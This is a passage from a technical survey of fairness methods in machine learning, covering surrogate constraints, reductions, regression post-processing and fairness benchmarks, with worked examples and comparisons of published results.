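### Surrogates that follow the decisions more closely

Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, give up convexity and replace the step function with a smooth S-shaped curve φ that rises from 0 to 1. Suppose that every person's φ is within γ of 0 or 1, and that the groups' averages of φ differ by at most ε. The approval rates then differ by at most

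(ε + γ)/(1 − γ).

The paper gives the bound as ε + γ, which is slightly too small. Suppose a quarter of one group has φ = 0.8 and the rest have 0, while everyone in the other group has 0.2. Both averages are 0.2, so ε can be 0, and γ is 0.2. The bound is therefore 0.2, but the approval rates are 25% and 0%. The correction matters little when γ is small.

No such bound holds for the linear surrogate, which has no upper or lower limit. A bounded curve must also be steep to approximate the true gap well. In the example with four scores per group, the ordinary sigmoid 1/(1 + e^−t) gives a gap of only 0.0002, because it is nearly a straight line between −0.3 and 0.3. Multiplying the scores by 50 first gives a gap of 0.49, close to the true 0.5.

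Khatti and colleagues tested this by setting a minimum ratio between the groups' approval rates for a neural network trained on Adult and a linear model trained on Law School. With the unscaled sigmoid, the achieved ratios were far from the requested ones, but multiplying the scores by 50 brought them close. But the resulting problem is non-convex, so a solver may return a model that is not the best within the limit.

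In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues limit differences in average loss between groups, because losses are continuous. Equal average losses do not ensure equal approval rates. Kliachkin and colleagues also found no training algorithm with convergence guarantees for problems this general.

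Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, ask when the model that minimises a surrogate objective also makes the best decisions under the original one. They assume unlimited data and place no restriction on the form of the model. The original objective is the classification risk plus λ times a signed measure of disparity, and the surrogate objective is L − λF. L₊ and L₋ are the surrogate losses for people who repaid and defaulted, F_a and F_b are the fairness terms for the two groups, and p is group a's share of the population. For demographic parity, with both kinds of mistake equally costly and a model that cannot use the protected attribute, the conditions concern only the slopes at the cut-off:

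1. L₊′(0) < L₋′(0)
2. L₊′(0) − L₋′(0) = F_a′(0) − F_b′(0)
3. ½·[L₊′(0) + L₋′(0)] = λ·[p·F_a′(0) + (1 − p)·F_b′(0)]

Logistic loss has slopes of −½ and ½, and a fairness term based on the covariance between group and score has slopes of −(1 − p) and p. These values satisfy all three conditions, so a linear fairness term can lead to optimal decisions. Hinge loss has slopes of −1 and 1, which violate the second condition unless the fairness term doubles too. Otherwise, the effective weight is λ/2.

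This does not contradict Lohaus and colleagues, because the two results concern different choices. Song and colleagues take λ as given, whereas a constraint that equalises average scores sets λ indirectly, usually at a value that does not equalise approval rates. SearchFair avoids this problem by choosing λ based on the decisions.

The result also requires λ to be small enough for the surrogate objective to have a minimum. Suppose the groups are of equal size and an applicant has a 10% chance of repaying and a 90% chance of belonging to the favoured group. With logistic loss and the covariance term, once this applicant's score is very low, lowering it by another point adds about 0.1 to the loss and removes 0.4λ from the penalty. If λ exceeds 0.25, the objective therefore falls without limit as the score falls. Regularisation keeps scores finite in practice, but a few extreme scores can dominate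 a linear fairness term.

### When the base learner is not exact

The guarantee of Agarwal and colleagues assumes an exact base learner, one that always finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error. The logistic regression and boosted trees in their experiments may not find it. Suppose a rule approves applicants when w·x > 0, and the training data contain three good borrowers with x = 1 and one defaulter with x = 10. A positive w misclassifies only the defaulter, while a negative w misclassifies all three good borrowers. Logistic regression still gives a negative w, because its loss grows with the size of a wrong score, and under a positive w the defaulter's score is ten times as large as each good borrower's.

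Let α be the most by which the base learner's classifier can exceed the lowest possible Lagrangian. The Q-player might then be able to gain ν + α when the algorithm stops, instead of ν. The λ-player's best reply requires only a list of violations, so its possible gain is still at most ν. The earlier derivation then gives

err(Q̂) + B·V ≤ err(Q) + 2ν + α,

where V is again the largest violation on the training data and Q is any predictor that meets the limits. At ν = 0.01, B = 100 and α = 0.05, the training error of Q̂ can be 7 percentage points above that of the best fair predictor, instead of 2. The bound on the violation rises only from 0.0102 to 0.0107.

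However, α may be much larger than the learner's shortfall on the original, unweighted data. With λ_a = 10 for a group that makes up 25% of the records, the weighting adds 30 to the loss for each approval in that group and subtracts 10 for each approval in the other, an average adjustment of 15 in absolute value. If the base learner's weighted error exceeds the minimum by 1% of that average, α is about 0.15. The user usually cannot compute α, because that would require solving the hard problem exactly. The stopping rule uses the same base learner, so it can miss a gain of up to α.

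The user can still measure V by applying the mixture to the training records. If the base learner never finds classifiers that offset one another's disparities, the user will see this in the measured violation. But the user loses the assurance that no fair predictor is much more accurate than the mixture.

This check distinguishes the reduction from methods that constrain only the training weights. For equal opportunity, *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) requires the total weights on positive examples in the two groups to differ by at most a small amount. The paper calls this a reweighting surrogate and notes that it does not formally guarantee fair predictions. The reduction instead adjusts the weights in response to the disparity of the classifiers they produce.

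### Penalty weights and tolerances

In a convex problem, every tolerance corresponds to some penalty weight λ, provided that at least one model is strictly within the limit. In the earlier model with two weights, the gap was 1/(1 + λ), so λ = 3 gives a gap of 0.25 and λ = 9 gives a gap of 0.1. If a change of units made every loss value ten times as large, the same gaps would require λ = 30 and λ = 90. A penalty weight that works on one data set is therefore a poor guide to the weight needed on another.

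*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) considers an institution that can set a separate selection threshold for each group and maximizes its utility minus λ times a convex penalty on the gap in selection rates. As λ grows from zero, the best policy moves from the one with the highest utility towards the one that satisfies the fairness constraint exactly.

Without convexity, a penalty can leave out useful models whatever its weight. In the earlier example with three candidates, no weight selected the model with 16% error and a 10-point gap. As λ passes 0.5, the selected model changes from the one with 10% error and a 20-point gap to the one with 20% error and no gap. A bank that allows a gap of 10 points would therefore end up with 20% error, although the omitted model meets the bank's limit with 16%. If the bank instead penalises the squared gap, with 10 points written as 0.10,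 the omitted model becomes the best choice for λ between 2 and 4.

SearchFair automatically searches for a penalty weight that reaches the required disparity, but its guarantee depends on the objective being strongly convex. The search was harder in Khatti and colleagues' experiments with non-convex surrogates. On the Law School data set, increasing the penalty weight did not always reduce disparity, while tightening a constraint did. Kliachkin and colleagues also prefer constraints, partly because practitioners find it easier to set one limit for each goal than to choose weights that may depend on the data set.

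A tolerance saves this effort only if it applies to the quantity the bank cares about. In a linear constraint, ε = 0.05 limits the gap in average scores, not the gap in approval rates. Khatti and colleagues found that a covariance constraint could also produce a desired ratio of approval rates, but that it was hard to know what covariance limit to set. The user of a convex constraint may therefore have to tune ε much like a penalty weight. The reduction's tolerance applies directly to the disparity in decisions.

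### From training data to new data

Even a limit on the right quantity holds only for the training records. SearchFair is a useful test of how well fairness carries over, because it searches for a gap of zero on the training data. These are its average absolute gaps on test data, first with a linear kernel and then with an RBF kernel:

| Data set | Training records | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
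|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10,000 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Dutch census | 10,000 | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Adult | 10,000 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.05 |
| COMPAS | 5,000 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.09 |
| Communities and Crime | 1,500 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.30 |
| German credit | 700 | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.04 |

Fairness carried over well to the test data on the three largest training sets, though the zero gaps on Adult are weak evidence of this because the linear models there were nearly constant. On COMPAS, the flexible kernel had larger gaps than the linear one. The worst results were for equal opportunity on Communities and Crime. That criterion uses only communities with above-average crime, which are probably rare among the mostly white communities, so the training data provide little information about that group's rate.

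Surrogate constraints that hold in training can also fail on test data. On COMPAS with the RBF kernel, the linear constraints for demographic parity required equal average scores in training, but the averages differed by 0.24 to 0.29 on test data. Lohaus and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Khatti and colleagues found that disparities were similar in training and testing on Adult, with 26,048 training records, and Law School, with 16,638. The large networks that Deng and colleagues trained on CelebA show that plentiful data may not prevent a gap between training and testing when a model fits its training data almost perfectly.

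Held-out data give a less biased estimate of disparity, but the estimate is noisy when the test set is small. Suppose a model approves exactly 80% of each of two groups, and the test set contains 100 people from one and 200 from the other. Chance alone produces an average absolute gap of about 4 points, as large as SearchFair's gaps on German credit, which had 300 test records. Even with 1,000 test records in each group, the measured gap has a standard error of 1.8 points, too large to confirm that a model meets a tolerance of 1 point.

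## Direct comparisons in regression

In *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020), Chzhen, Denis, Hebiri, Oneto and Pontil tested their own post-processing method and three earlier approaches to fair regression on the same data: the convex penalty of Berk and colleagues, the convex constraint of Oneto, Donini and Pontil, and the reduction of Agarwal, Dudík and Wu. Their fairness criterion was demographic parity, and they allowed models to use the protected attribute for prediction.

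### The 2020 comparison

The experiments used five data sets. In Communities and Crime, the two groups were 970 communities with a larger share of black residents and 1,024 with a smaller share. In Law School and NLSY, a US survey of young people, the task was to predict grade point averages, and race was the protected attribute. Student Performance contains the final grades of 649 pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools, and a confidential data set contains the first-semester grades of 5,000 university students. Gender was the protected attribute in these last two.

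The team made 30 random splits of each data set, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. They chose settings with the two-step procedure of Donini and colleagues, taking the lowest KS disparity among settings with a cross-validation error within 10% of the best. The table gives the mean squared error followed by the KS disparity, both averaged over the test sets:

| Model | Communities and Crime | Law School | NLSY | Student Performance | University |
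|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | .033 / .55 | .107 / .15 | .153 / .73 | 4.77 / .50 | 2.24 / .14 |
| Linear, Berk penalty | .037 / .16 | .121 / .10 | .189 / .49 | 5.28 / .32 | 2.43 / .05 |
| Linear, Oneto constraint | .037 / .14 | .112 / .07 | .156 / .50 | 5.02 / .23 | 2.44 / .05 |
| Linear, post-processed | .041 / .12 | .141 / .02 | .203 / .09 | 5.62 / .04 | 2.98 / .02 |
| Kernel | .024 / .52 | .040 / .09 | .061 / .58 | 3.85 / .47 | 1.43 / .10 |
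| Kernel, Oneto constraint | .028 / .19 | .046 / .05 | .066 / .06 | 4.07 / .18 | 1.46 / .04 |
| Kernel, post-processed | .034 / .09 | .056 / .01 | .081 / .03 | 4.46 / .03 | 1.71 / .02 |
| Forest | .020 / .45 | .046 / .11 | .055 / .55 | 3.59 / .45 | 1.31 / .10 |
| Forest, Agarwal reduction | .029 / .13 | .050 / .04 | .065 / .07 | 3.87 / .07 | 1.40 / .02 |
| Forest, post-processed | .033 / .08 | .064 / .02 | .070 / .03 | 4.18 / .02 | 1.49 / .01 |

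Errors are not comparable between data sets, because the targets in the first three range from 0 to 1 and those in the other two are in grade points.

The team ran the Berk penalty only on linear models and the reduction only on random forests, so the table cannot separate the effect of the fairness method from that of the model. On NLSY, the penalty left a disparity of .49 and the reduction one of .07. But the Oneto constraint left .50 with a linear model and .06 with a kernel model, so changing the model alone can make a difference that large. The linear models on NLSY were also poor predictors. An error of .153 means a typical miss of about 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, while predicting 0.5 for everyone would have an error of at most .25 and no disparity.

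On all five data sets, the kernel model with the Oneto constraint and the forest with the reduction had lower error and lower disparity than the unconstrained linear model. Someone with a linear model might therefore gain more from changing the model than from choosing carefully among fairness methods.

On linear models, the constraint had lower error and lower disparity than the penalty on Law School and Student Performance. On Communities and Crime it had the same error and slightly lower disparity, and on NLSY it had nearly the same disparity and much lower error. The two were practically tied on the university data.

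This comparison puts the Berk penalty at a disadvantage because the penalty was not designed to achieve demographic parity. In Communities and Crime, the average crime rate (rescaled to 0–1) was .35 in one group and .13 in the other, so even a perfectly accurate model would have a large KS disparity. The table shows that the penalty is a weak tool for demographic parity, but it does not test how well the penalty achieves the kind of fairness it was designed for.

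The kernel model with the Oneto constraint and the forest with the reduction had similar errors. The constraint matched the reduction's disparity on NLSY but left more on Student Performance (.18 against .07) and on Communities and Crime (.19 against .13). The unconstrained kernel and forest models had similar disparities, so the starting point does not explain the difference. A likelier reason is that the constraint equalises average predictions, while the reduction limits the gap at every cut-off on its grid.

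On four data sets, the reduction had lower error and lower disparity than another method for forests, by Raff and colleagues, which changes how the trees grow. On the university data, the two methods had equal disparity and nearly equal error.

Oneto and Pontil helped devise one of the methods in the comparison, and all five authors devised another. For the reduction, they used prototype code that its developers had shared with them. People usually know best how to get good performance from their own methods, so the comparison may favor these two, though that doesn't invalidate the results.

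### How far to trust small differences

The comparison gives one pair of error and disparity values for each method on each data set and model, so it doesn't show how each method trades one against the other. On Communities and Crime, the reduction had an error of .029 and a disparity of .13, while the post-processed forest had .033 and .08, so neither was better on both measures. A tighter slack might have lowered the reduction's disparity to .08, but the results don't show whether its error would then have been above or below .033. The team listed the ranges they searched for the regularisation, kernel and tree settings, but not for the penalty's weight or the reduction's slack. The 10% rule did not hold the methods to a common error level, since the reduction's error on Communities and Crime was 45% above that of the plain forest.

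The reported standard deviations are also hard to interpret. For most entries they are close to a tenth of the average, whether the data set has 649 records or 20,649. A Law School test set has about 6,200 records, so the measured error should normally vary by only a few per cent between test sets.

Some of the disparities look too small for the size of the test sets. A Student Performance test set has about 195 pupils. Even if a model's scores had exactly the same continuous distribution for boys and girls, two samples of about 97 would have an average KS distance of about .12 by chance. Yet the table has averages of .02 to .07 for several methods. Many tied predictions, or calibration on the test records, could produce lower values. Until someone reruns the experiments, the large reductions in disparity relative to the unconstrained models deserve more confidence than the ranking of methods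 with disparities below about .10.

### Mapping ranks to a common score

The team's own method starts from any trained regression model and changes its predictions. Write F_s(v) for the share of group s with a prediction of at most v, and Q_s(u) for the prediction at rank u in group s. A person in group s with the prediction v gets the new prediction

g = Σ_r p_r·Q_r(F_s(v)),

where the sum runs over all groups r and p_r is a group's share of the population. This is the squared-loss rule that Feng and colleagues later extended to other losses: people at the same rank in their groups get the same score.

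Suppose an employer uses predicted market pay to set salaries. The median prediction is 40,000 in a minority that makes up 25% of staff and 48,000 in the majority. People at the median of either group then get 0.25 × 40,000 + 0.75 × 48,000 = 46,000. The minority employee gains 6,000 and the majority employee loses 2,000. The total wage bill stays the same because the majority is three times as large.

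This average is the most accurate choice under squared loss, provided the original predictions are the best possible. Demographic parity requires all groups to share one curve Q(u) of predictions by rank. The cheapest way to move a group onto that curve is to keep its members in order, which adds

Σ_s p_s·(Q_s(u) − Q(u))²

to the squared error at rank u. The weighted mean minimises this sum. With two groups a and b, the minimum is p_a·p_b·(Q_a(u) − Q_b(u))², or 12 in the example if pay is in thousands.

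The squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two groups' predictions is the average squared gap between predictions at equal ranks. The paper's title refers to the groups' Wasserstein barycentre, which is the distribution with the lowest weighted sum of these squared distances to all the groups.

The method needs unlabelled records with known group membership. It splits each group's records in half, using one half to estimate ranks and the other to estimate the predictions at each rank. It also adds a tiny random number to every prediction to break ties. If the smaller group has N unlabelled records, the expected KS disparity between two groups is at most 6/√(N + 1), whatever the original model and the data. This bound is 0.06 for 10,000 records and 0.60 for 100.

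The post-processed models had the lowest disparity in all 15 combinations of data set and model type, but the highest error in 14 of them. The team calculated that, on forests, post-processing increased error by about 12% on average and improved fairness by about 53% compared with the reduction. The fairness average gives equal weight to changes of very different sizes. On the university data, for example, a fall in disparity from .02 to .01 counts as a 50% improvement.

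An employer who does not need exact parity can blend the two predictions. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression*, measure unfairness by the groups' weighted average squared distance from the barycentre. To reduce it to a fraction α of its original value, the best predictor is

√α·(original prediction) + (1 − √α)·(fair prediction),

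and the extra error is (1 − √α)² times that of exact parity. Halving the unfairness therefore costs only about 8.6% as much as removing it. This sounds better than it is, because the measure is squared. Halving it reduces the gap at each rank by just 29%. Halving the gaps themselves, so that the two employees get 43,000 and 47,000, costs 25% as much as closing them.

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, apply the same map only among people with similar underlying ability, which they assume can be recovered from the data. They divide ability into intervals and match ranks within each one. People in a narrower interval are more alike, but there are fewer records for estimating their ranks. With the best width, the bound on unfairness shrinks roughly like n^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes eight times as much data.

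All these versions need the protected attribute for every new prediction.

### Plug-in estimation and recalibration

The same five researchers published a second post-processing method in the same year. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression via Plug-in Estimator and Recalibration With Statistical Guarantees*, allow only 2L + 1 evenly spaced predictions and attach a price λ_ℓ to each value q_ℓ. After training an ordinary model f, they use unlabelled records to find prices at which both groups receive each value equally often. A person in group s then gets the value with the lowest

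p_s·(f(x, s) − q_ℓ)² − s·λ_ℓ,

where s is 1 for one group and −1 for the other.

Suppose the groups make up 25% and 75% of the population, and someone's original prediction is 0.6. The nearest values on the grid are 0.5 and 0.75. Without prices, both groups would get 0.5. If the price at 0.75 is 0.005 and the price at 0.5 is zero, the totals are:

| Group | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.75 | New prediction |
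|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of population (s = 1) | 0.0025 | 0.0006 | 0.75 |
| 75% of population (s = −1) | 0.0075 | 0.0219 | 0.5 |

The dual variables act like the reduction's signed multipliers, favouring a value for one group and discouraging it for the other. But finding them is a small convex problem, so the method needs no further calls to a learner.

Choosing L involves the same kind of trade-off as choosing the reduction's grid. The bound on disparity grows like √L and shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of unlabelled records. The researchers suggest L = N^(1/4), which gives 21 possible predictions for 10,000 records. On Communities and Crime, going from L = 6 to L = 12 lowered both error and disparity, so the researchers suspect the bounds are too loose for fine grids.

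They compared this method with the same baselines on the same five data sets. This time, they divided the range of predictions into bins and averaged the difference between the groups' shares over the bins. They repeated this for several bin widths and took the largest result, which they call DDP. The table gives error followed by DDP:

| Model | Communities and Crime | Law School | NLSY | Student Performance | University |
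|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Berk penalty | .037 / .027 | .121 / .102 | .188 / .081 | 5.42 / .160 | 2.47 / .051 |
| Linear, Oneto constraint | .036 / .024 | .112 / .071 | .157 / .083 | 5.07 / .118 | 2.43 / .055 |
| Linear, plug-in | .035 / .037 | .117 / .037 | .179 / .027 | 5.13 / .058 | 2.63 / .039 |
| Kernel, Oneto constraint | .028 / .032 | .046 / .053 | .066 / .010 | 3.98 / .092 | 1.45 / .044 |
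| Kernel, plug-in | .032 / .019 | .051 / .021 | .071 / .009 | 4.10 / .031 | 1.52 / .025 |
| Forest, Agarwal reduction | .030 / .022 | .051 / .044 | .065 / .012 | 3.91 / .035 | 1.40 / .021 |
| Forest, plug-in | .031 / .016 | .060 / .031 | .064 / .009 | 3.95 / .027 | 1.42 / .019 |

The plug-in method had the lowest DDP in 14 of the 15 combinations of data set and model. The exception was Communities and Crime with linear models, where both convex methods did better. With forests, the plug-in method had less disparity than the reduction on every data set. Its error was within 4% of the reduction's on four data sets, but about 18% higher on Law School.

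The second table does not independently confirm the first, because the baselines' errors are nearly the same in both and their DDP is close to a fixed multiple of their KS disparity within each data set: about one sixth on Communities and Crime and on NLSY, one half on Student Performance, and one on the other two. If the same multiples hold for the plug-in method, its KS disparity with forests was between those of the reduction and the barycentre method. Its error was also between theirs on most data sets. In that case, the plug-in method offers a different trade-off between error and disparity and is not clearly better than either.

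The theory requires separate labelled and unlabelled samples. The benchmark data sets had no extra unlabelled records, so the researchers used the labelled records for both samples.

### Without the protected attribute at prediction

Both tables are of little help to a lender that cannot use race. Chzhen and colleagues tested this case in 2024 by comparing the reduction with their own post-processing method for unlabelled data. They found few competitors with public code and said the reduction appeared to be the gold standard among in-processing methods for this problem.

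They used Communities and Crime and Law School, with 40% of each data set for training, 40% as unlabelled data and 20% for testing. Their own post-processing method started from a linear regression for the outcome and a logistic regression for the group. They trained the reduction once on the training data alone, which reflects a setting where labels are expensive. They also trained it on the training data plus the unlabelled 40% with its labels restored, which gives the reduction information that the post-processing method does not use in its second stage.

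The experiments used five fairness limits, with ten repetitions of each, so the results show a trade-off. The post-processing method was competitive with the reduction in both cases and sometimes better. The reduction's runs took 13.5 hours on a computer with 16 GB of memory. If that covers both data sets and both ways of training, there were 200 runs averaging about four minutes each. Both methods produce randomised predictions, so the objection to random decisions applies to both.

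In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) found that guessing each person's group and then applying the barycentre method generally fails to achieve fairness. In their example, this left the original gap between the groups in place. Their alternative, FAUST, also takes into account how strongly a person's features point to one group. It pairs people whose features point to different groups and moves their predictions towards each other, with the larger change going to the person whose features give the stronger signal. Someone whose features are equally common in both groups keeps the original prediction.

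FAUST's two penalties distribute the adjustment differently. When the model can use the protected attribute, the Wasserstein penalty divides the gap within every pair by the same factor, 1 + λ/(p_a·p_b). In the salary example, λ = 0.1875 halves every gap. The total variation penalty gives a pair equal predictions if p_a·p_b times their squared gap is below λ, and otherwise leaves both predictions unchanged. With pay in thousands and λ = 6, it closes gaps of up to about 5,700 but leaves the gap of 8,000 between the two median employees unchanged. The total variation penalty is therefore a poor choice for an employer who cares most about the largest gaps.

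Generali Lince and colleagues report that FAUST matches or outperforms the best earlier methods on the Law School and Communities and Crime datasets. Those methods include the 2024 post-processing method, which allows an indirect comparison between FAUST and the reduction. The comparison is weak because the two studies may not have used the same splits, settings or disparity measures.

### Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026

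In *FairReweighing*, Xi and Yu (2025) include the 2019 reduction in a comparison based on separation, the counterpart of equalized odds for real-valued outcomes. To measure violations, they train one model to predict a person's group from the true outcome and another to predict it from both the true outcome and the regression model's prediction. If the second model does better, the regression model's prediction carries extra information about the group.

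Their own method reweights the training data before an ordinary learner uses it. They report that it improves separation more than earlier methods while keeping accuracy high. The reduction has the same disadvantage here that the Berk penalty had in 2020, because it enforces demographic parity or limits the loss in each group, and neither implies separation. The result is useful to someone who wants separation, but it does not show that reweighting is better for demographic parity.

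Feng and colleagues compared post-processing methods on tasks that use losses other than squared error. In the first, they predicted quantiles of the crime rate in Communities and Crime, with four groups based on a community's predominant race. Over 100 random splits, their method had a lower loss than an earlier post-processing method by Liu and colleagues, while keeping KS disparity low. They attribute this to minimising the quantile loss directly, whereas the earlier method finds the fair predictor closest to the original in squared distance. In the second, they predicted how many daily activities older Americans needed help with, using marital status as the protected attribute. The only baseline for this task was ordinary Poisson regression, although Do and colleagues had already applied their convex penalty to the same kind of outcome.

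## Benchmarks of fair classification

In the regression comparisons, most fairness methods were tested with only one kind of model, so it was hard to separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Several teams have since run many classification methods on the same data with the same code. Most of these teams used neural networks, where fairness penalties that are convex with linear models are generally no longer convex.

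### Penalties on neural networks

The penalties of Berk and colleagues are convex because a linear model's score is linear in its weights. A neural network multiplies weights from successive layers, so its score is not linear in them and the same penalties can be non-convex. For example, suppose a network with two weights, u and v, gives an applicant with feature x the score v·max(0, u·x). If u is not negative, an applicant from group a with x = 1 scores u·v, and one from group b with x = 0 scores 0. The squared gap between their scores is (u·v)². It is 0 at (u, v) = (2, 0) and at (0, 2), but 1 at the midpoint (1, 1), where convexity would require it to be at most 0.

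The prediction loss stops being convex for the same reason, so training can produce different models depending on the initial weights and the order of the records.

Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, tested such penalties in 45,079 training runs. They used ten tabular data sets and four image data sets, each with yes/no labels and two groups at a time. Five of the tabular sets come from the American Community Survey (ACS), a large US census survey that later benchmarks also use. They compared ordinary training with these methods:

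| Method | What it adds to training |
|---|---|
| DiffDP, DiffEopp, DiffEodd | a smooth version of the gap in demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds |
| PRemover | the mutual information between predictions and the protected attribute |
| HSIC | a measure of dependence that compares pairs of records |
| AdvDebias, LAFTR | a second network that tries to guess the protected attribute |

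FFB includes no reduction, so it can rank the penalties only against one another and against the two adversarial methods.

HSIC had the best trade-off between accuracy and disparity overall, though it did worse on images. A larger weight reliably lowered disparity with every method except AdvDebias, whose results were scattered. Accuracy was stable during training, but disparity varied much more between runs. Han and colleagues found that disparity settled if they stopped training only after the learning rate fell below 0.00001.

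They also checked whether the data sets have enough disparity to test anything. These are some of the gaps in approval rates after ordinary training, in percentage points, with standard deviations over ten runs:

| Data set | Protected attribute | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | gender | 16.7 ± 0.7 |
| COMPAS | race | 16.8 ± 3.5 |
| ACSIncome | race | 9.8 ± 0.4 |
| German credit | gender | 7.4 ± 4.4 |
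| ACSPublicCoverage | gender | 2.1 ± 0.6 |
| ACSMobility | gender | 0.2 ± 0.2 |

They advise against using the last three to study fairness, because the gap is either tiny or too variable.

*Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues, 2024) reran FFB's code on its tabular data and varied the batch size, learning rate and network architecture, which FFB had kept fixed. On Adult, HSIC no longer had a consistent lead, since PRemover and DiffDP did as well or better under some settings. HSIC was also weaker on COMPAS and German credit. It compares pairs of records within a batch, and the batches for these small data sets were small. With each method at its best settings, several had similar trade-offs on almost every data set.

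Because the methods differ so little in accuracy and disparity, other differences matter more. On the largest non-ACS data set, DiffDP took about as long as ordinary training (just under seven minutes), while HSIC took ten. The researchers also measured the share of people who would get different decisions from models of similar accuracy. On Adult, it was 17% with ordinary training, 28% with HSIC, 30% with DiffDP and 47% with AdvDebias. A penalised network gives the same applicant the same decision every time, but for many applicants that decision depends on arbitrary choices made in training. The objection to randomised predictors therefore partly applies to these networks.

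### How much disparity varies between runs

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, studied where this variation comes from. They trained a small network on ACSIncome 50 times for each setup and measured the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. This average varied far more between runs than the F1 score did, even with methods designed to reduce disparity, such as reweighting.

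Most of the variation came from the order in which the network was trained on the records. The spread shrank sharply when runs shared the same order but had different initial weights, and it stayed as large as before when they shared initial weights but had different orders. Predictions for small groups are less certain, so the latest updates can easily change them. Disparity even jumped between consecutive passes through the data within a single run.

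The spread across the passes of one run can therefore be used to estimate the spread across many runs with little computation. A developer can also manipulate the result by choosing the order of records. The researchers did this for a single pass and could lower disparity about as well as existing methods do, or raise it, with little effect on overall accuracy.

If a convex problem has a unique solution, a solver run to convergence finds the same model whatever the order of the records. The model still depends on which records are in the training sample.

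Benchmarks need enough runs to average out such variation. Suppose two methods are each run five times on COMPAS, and both have the standard deviation of 3.5 points that Han and colleagues found for ordinary training. The difference between their average gaps then has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a lead of 3 or 4 points could easily be chance. On ACSIncome, the standard error would be only about 0.25 points.

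### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested both reductions from the 2018 paper against post-processing. They argue that earlier comparisons were flawed because researchers compared methods built on base models of different quality and required exact equality from post-processing while allowing other methods some slack.

To correct both, Cruz and Hardt proceeded as follows:

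1. Train 1,000 models on each data set, some with a fairness method and some without.
2. "Unprocess" each model. This means keeping its scores but choosing a new cut-off for each group to maximise accuracy, with no limit on disparity.
3. Pick the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation data.
4. Post-process that one model, choosing cut-offs for each group that maximise accuracy while keeping the gap in equalized odds below a limit r. Repeat for a range of limits.
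5. Compare the results on test data with all 1,000 original models.

Suppose an ordinary model has 82% accuracy and a gap of 20 points, and a fair model has 79% accuracy and a gap of 5 points. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the fair model's accuracy to only 81%, the ordinary model has the better scores. One would then expect the ordinary model to reach at least 79% accuracy when post-processed to a gap of 5 points.

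Step 4 is a linear program. Each cut-off gives a group one pair of false and true positive rates, and choosing between two cut-offs at random gives the pairs in between. The program selects a pair for each group so that no two groups differ by more than r on either rate. At r = 0 all groups must share one pair, which can require random decisions in the groups with more predictive scores. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, setting r to 5 percentage points made random decisions unnecessary.

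The main experiments used five ACS data sets with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records and four racial groups. The models were boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. Cruz and Hardt combined them with exponentiated gradient, grid search, a fair version of boosted trees called FairGBM, and two pre-processing methods, wherever the software allowed. They tried 50 randomly chosen settings for each of the 20 resulting combinations. They also repeated the experiment with two groups and added a medical survey of 49,075 people, for a total of 11,000 models.

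Among the fairness methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM had the best trade-offs. But the most accurate model, once post-processed, matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. The comparison favored the other models, since Cruz and Hardt chose the model to post-process on validation data and compared it with the test results of all the others. The reductions also took 10 to 100 times as long to train as the base model, while the linear program usually took a few seconds.

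On ACSMobility, the most accurate model after unprocessing was a boosted-tree model trained with the grid-search reduction. A reduction can therefore produce good scores, even if one then discards its decisions.

### Why post-processing can match a reduction

The reduction's cost formulas suggest an explanation. Suppose the base learner is perfect and knows each applicant's group. For an applicant in group a with repayment probability q, approval has an expected cost of (1 − q)(1 + δ_(a,0)) + q·δ_(a,1), and refusal has an expected cost of q. As long as the denominator below is positive, the learner approves when

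q > (1 + δ_(a,0)) / (2 + δ_(a,0) − δ_(a,1)).

This gives each group its own cut-off. In the earlier example for equal opportunity, the surcharges were −0.32 for good borrowers in group a, 0.08 for good borrowers in group b, and zero for defaulters, which gives cut-offs of 0.43 in group a and 0.52 in group b. When the probabilities are accurate, post-processing can therefore set these cut-offs directly, with less computation than the reduction.

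The argument fails if the model cannot estimate the probabilities well. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, cite examples by Woodworth and colleagues in which post-processing does worse than in-processing because the available models are too restricted. Cruz and Hardt think such cases did not arise in their data because boosted trees predict tabular outcomes nearly as well as possible. None of their models based on logistic regression came close to the frontier, so their result is weak evidence for someone who has to deploy a linear model. They also did not test images or text.

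### The need for the protected attribute

Group-specific cut-offs require knowing each applicant's group at prediction time. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, object that this raises privacy concerns and is often infeasible. Access to the group also gives post-processing an advantage over a model that is not allowed to use it, as the proof by Lipton and colleagues implies.

One response is to estimate the group. OxonFair, a toolkit that Defrance and colleagues describe in *BiMi Sheets*, can adjust cut-offs using inferred groups. Xian and Zhao's method, LinearPost, trains one model to predict the label and another to predict the group. For demographic parity, it approves an applicant with features x when

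P(Y = 1 | x) ≥ Σ_a P(A = a | x)·t_a,

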